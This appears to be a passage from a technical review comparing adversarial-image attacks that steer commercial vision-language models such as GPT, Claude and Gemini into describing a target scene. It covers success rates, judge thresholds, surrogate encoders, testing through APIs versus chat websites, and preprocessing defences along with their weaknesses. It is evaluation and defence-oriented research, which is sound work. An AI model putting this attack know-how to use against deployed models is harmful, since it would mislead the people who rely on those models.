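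Some of these models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this made little difference to FRA-Attack's success rate. Switching reasoning on changed the rate from 44.5% to 46.1% of pairs on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives, and that reasoning afterwards can't recover it.

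### How far the comparisons hold

Three of the papers agree closely on the older attacks. In the tests of Wang, Yuan and Jia respectively, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 23.0%, 23.4% and 21.9% of pairs, and M-Attack-v2 in 36.9%, 37.9% and 38.3%. This is good evidence that the measurement is repeatable, although the Wang and Jia papers share an author.

VISTA's paper is the exception. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a 9% success rate for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where Yuan and colleagues found 42.1% and Jia and colleagues 42.5%. Their success threshold of 0.3 is lower than the one in the other two tests, which can only raise the rate, so it makes the gap harder to explain. They present VISTA's 64% to 70% on this model as a large improvement over FOA's 20%, but FOA reached 47% to 49% in the other two tests, even with the stricter threshold. VISTA's margins on Claude therefore need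 independent replication.

VISTA comes in two versions. One learns where to place the perturbation from an open model and never queries the target beforehand. The other is a hybrid attack that sends the target 121 queries per picture. The hybrid version succeeded more often, scoring 97% against 93% on GPT-5, 85% against 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% against 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A lead of four pairs out of 100 could arise by chance at least 12.5% of the time, so it is still uncertain whether the queries help.

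The comparison with M-Attack-v2 in the August table has a different problem. Jia and colleagues state that the baselines used the same five surrogate encoders as IAU-FOA, but the baselines' scores look like those from smaller sets. On the open model InternVL3-78B, M-Attack scored 44.0% in their test. Wang and colleagues got 43.1% with M-Attack's usual three encoders and 66.1% with the five. FOA and M-Attack-v2 show the same pattern. The comparison with MPCAttack is more reliable because it normally uses all five encoders.

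Even there, the advantage is clearer than its cause. In a smaller test on six commercial models, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% and MPCAttack 69.0%. IAU-FOA fell to 67.5% without the copies in altered brightness and colour, and to 69.2% without the matching of clusters, both about the same as MPCAttack. The copies also require several gradient calculations per step, so the natural control would be MPCAttack with the same copies.

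That smaller test used 100 pairs. On the full 1,000, IAU-FOA scored only 75.0% against the same six models. MPCAttack and M-Attack-v2 also scored about ten points higher on the 100 pairs, so those pairs were easier, and the gap probably does not come from tuning IAU-FOA to them. A random 100 would seldom differ this much from the full set, which is a reason to distrust any single rate from a set of that size.

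Jia and colleagues chose the attack's settings by comparing 12 combinations on 100 pairs and six commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which produced about 7,200 answers. Each finished picture needs only one request, but these earlier requests count as set-up queries because their answers shaped the attack. The test on the five August models is cleaner because none of them was used for tuning.

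### Turning a sentence into a success

Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues give the judge the same scale in its instructions. A score from 0.5 to 0.7 means that the descriptions share a subject but details are missing or the perspective differs, and a score from 0.3 to 0.5 means that they share only a general theme. They also instruct the judge to ignore fine detail and not to lower the score for extra information.

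Suppose the original picture shows a bicycle at a wall, and the target model describes the example picture as "A brown dog leaps for a red frisbee on a beach". The keywords are "dog", "frisbee" and "beach". Here are three possible answers to the attacked picture, with invented scores:

| Answer | Score | At least 0.3 | At least 0.5 | More than 0.5 | At least 0.7 | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
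| A dog stands on the sand beside the sea. | 0.6 | success | success | success | failure | 2 |
| Two children play ball on a beach. | 0.4 | success | failure | failure | failure | 1 |
| A dog sits next to a bicycle at a wall. | 0.5 | success | success | failure | failure | 1 |

The first answer is a success at a threshold of 0.5 but a failure at 0.7. The second counts only under VISTA's threshold, although the dog is missing. The third shows two further problems. It still includes the bicycle, which the rule allows, just as the matching rate for label lists ignores whether the correct label remains. Its score of exactly 0.5 also passes if the rule is "at least 0.5" but fails if it is "more than 0.5". This may affect many pictures, because language models tend to give round numbers.

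Wang and colleagues scored the same attacked pictures at five thresholds, and the effect is large:

| Target model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 50.5% | 41.3% | 25.5% | 7.9% |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | 60.0% | 49.6% | 30.7% | 9.5% |

PRAF-Attack stayed ahead of its seven rivals at every threshold, so the ranking depends less on the threshold than the success rates do. The first column is the relevant one if the chat model only has to mention a dog, and the columns further right are relevant if it has to describe a particular scene, with the frisbee and the beach. The last column is hard to interpret because a model that describes the same photograph twice may not always produce two sentences that score above 0.9 against each other. A tester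 can find this ceiling on the success rate by asking for a second description of each example picture and sending both descriptions to the judge.

Counting keywords is an alternative to using a judge's score, and the two methods can rank attacks differently. On GPT-5, the query-assisted version of VISTA had a success rate of 97% by the judge's score, and M-Attack had 96%. But VISTA's answers matched at least two of three keywords in only 39% of cases, against 63% for M-Attack. Keyword counts can also mislead, because a description of the bicycle that mentions a faint dog-like shape would match one keyword.

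Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also compared the judge with people. Human raters agreed with it on 93.7% of 300 samples, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce. The two published numbers imply a $p_e$ of about 67%. Agreement is therefore good, but 19 samples remain in dispute. If all 19 erred in the same direction, the success rate would be off by six points, nearly as much as IAU-FOA's lead on Claude Opus 5. The figure also supports a threshold of 0.3, and says little about whether people would draw the line at 0.5 in the same place as the judge.

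### Pairs that resemble each other from the start

Because the pairs are random, some originals will resemble their examples before any attack. Two street scenes, for instance, could score 0.5 without a perturbation. The best control is to send the judge the description of the untouched original, but an attack that almost always fails is a fair substitute. COA, an older attack, succeeded on at most 0.2% of pairs on the six commercial models in Jia and colleagues' main test, so accidental resemblance must be rare at that threshold.

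Resemblance between the original and the example could still make an attack easier. Jia and colleagues measured it with CLIP and found an average similarity of 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones on commercial models. The difference is tiny, but successes had the higher average on all 12 models they checked.

The missing control matters most for the open model Gemma-3-27B. FRA-Attack succeeded on only 28.0% of pairs there, compared with 57% to 87% on five other open models, so Gemma appears robust. But four weak attacks that succeeded on at most 2% of pairs on those five models reached 9% to 16% on Gemma, and their average similarity was several times higher. Perhaps Gemma's descriptions of different pictures are more alike than the other models' are. If so, part of the 28% is not due to the attack, and Gemma is even harder to steer than it appears.

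### APIs and chat websites

Wang and colleagues sent their pictures through the companies' official APIs. A member of the public is more likely to use a website or an app, which may shrink or recompress an upload, add instructions that the user doesn't see, or choose a model automatically. Any of these could change the result, so a rate measured through the API may not hold for the website or app. To measure the rate there, a tester has to upload the files through that interface and note the date, since the model behind any of these interfaces can change without notice.

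Another difference from ordinary use is that these tests used pictures 224 pixels a side, while phone photographs are several thousand pixels a side. The perturbations were also not especially faint. The image quality that Wang and colleagues report for PRAF-Attack implies a root-mean-square change of about 10 steps out of 255. The change was about 12 for MPCAttack, so PRAF-Attack's better results did not come from changing the pictures more.

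### Whether "open-set" still fits

These attacks are open-set in the broad sense, because nobody outside the companies knows what data the targets were trained on. The finer distinction between same classes and other classes doesn't apply here, since neither the attacker's models nor the targets have a fixed list of classes.

It is doubtful that the surrogate and target share no training images, as the narrow sense requires. CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, and the makers of commercial chat models very likely used web pictures too. The test pictures are also public, so both models may have seen them in training. In the terms of Suya and colleagues, this is probably a transfer attack with partial overlap and pretrained surrogates.

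Using a surrogate model related to the target may help an attack a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others. Wang and colleagues added two encoders to M-Attack, one of them from the small model InternVL3-1B. The attack's success rate rose by 23 points on InternVL3-78B, a large model of the same family, and by 8 to 11 points on five other open models. The smallest increase was on InternVL3.5-14B, even though it is also closely related to InternVL3-1B.

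Variety among the surrogates matters. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three CLIP encoders with one, FRA-Attack's success fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini. The attack seems to depend on features that several encoders share. It is an open question whether encoders share these features because they saw the same web pictures or because any good encoder would learn them. Answering it would require training encoders on separate collections and attacking one using the others as surrogates, as Feng and colleagues did with small classifiers.

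### Defences and failures

A provider can process every picture before the model sees it. Jia and colleagues tried six such defences on the set of 100 pairs, averaged over six commercial models:

| Defence | What it does | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | compresses the file | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| 4-bit colour | leaves 16 levels per colour value | 60.5% | 77.8% |
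| Total-variation minimization | smooths small fluctuations | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | compresses and rebuilds with a network | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | replaces each value by the median of a 3 × 3 block | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | rebuilds with a network trained to remove perturbations | 38.2% | 58.7% |

Ordinary JPEG compression hardly helps. The simple median filter did about as well as the two networks, but IAU-FOA still succeeded on three pairs in five. Wang and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and removes it with an image generator, on four open models. It cut the success rate of PRAF-Attack from 88.6% to 42.7% and that of M-Attack from 60.7% to 13.8%. Defences may therefore be much less effective against newer attacks than against older ones.

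These attacks did not take the defence into account, but an attacker who knows the filter could. Filters also degrade clean pictures. A median filter blurs small print, which matters to customers who upload receipts, so a test of a defence should report how well the model describes clean pictures with the defence in place.

The attacks can fail even against models with no defence. Wang and colleagues found that PRAF-Attack works poorly when the example picture is full of dense text and the original has strong black-and-white patterns. Some published attacks barely work on current models. AnyAttack, another method from 2025, had a success rate of at most 1% on every commercial model that Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested.

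A failure reported by the developers of a rival attack is weaker evidence, though. AdvDiffVLM creates its pictures with an image generator and doesn't keep to the bound of 16/255. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded on 27.7% of pairs when Jia and colleagues ran it, and on 1% when Yuan and colleagues did. The second test used only 100 pairs, but chance cannot explain such a wide gap. The two set-ups must have differed in a way that matters, and a reader who saw only the second result would conclude that the attack does not work.
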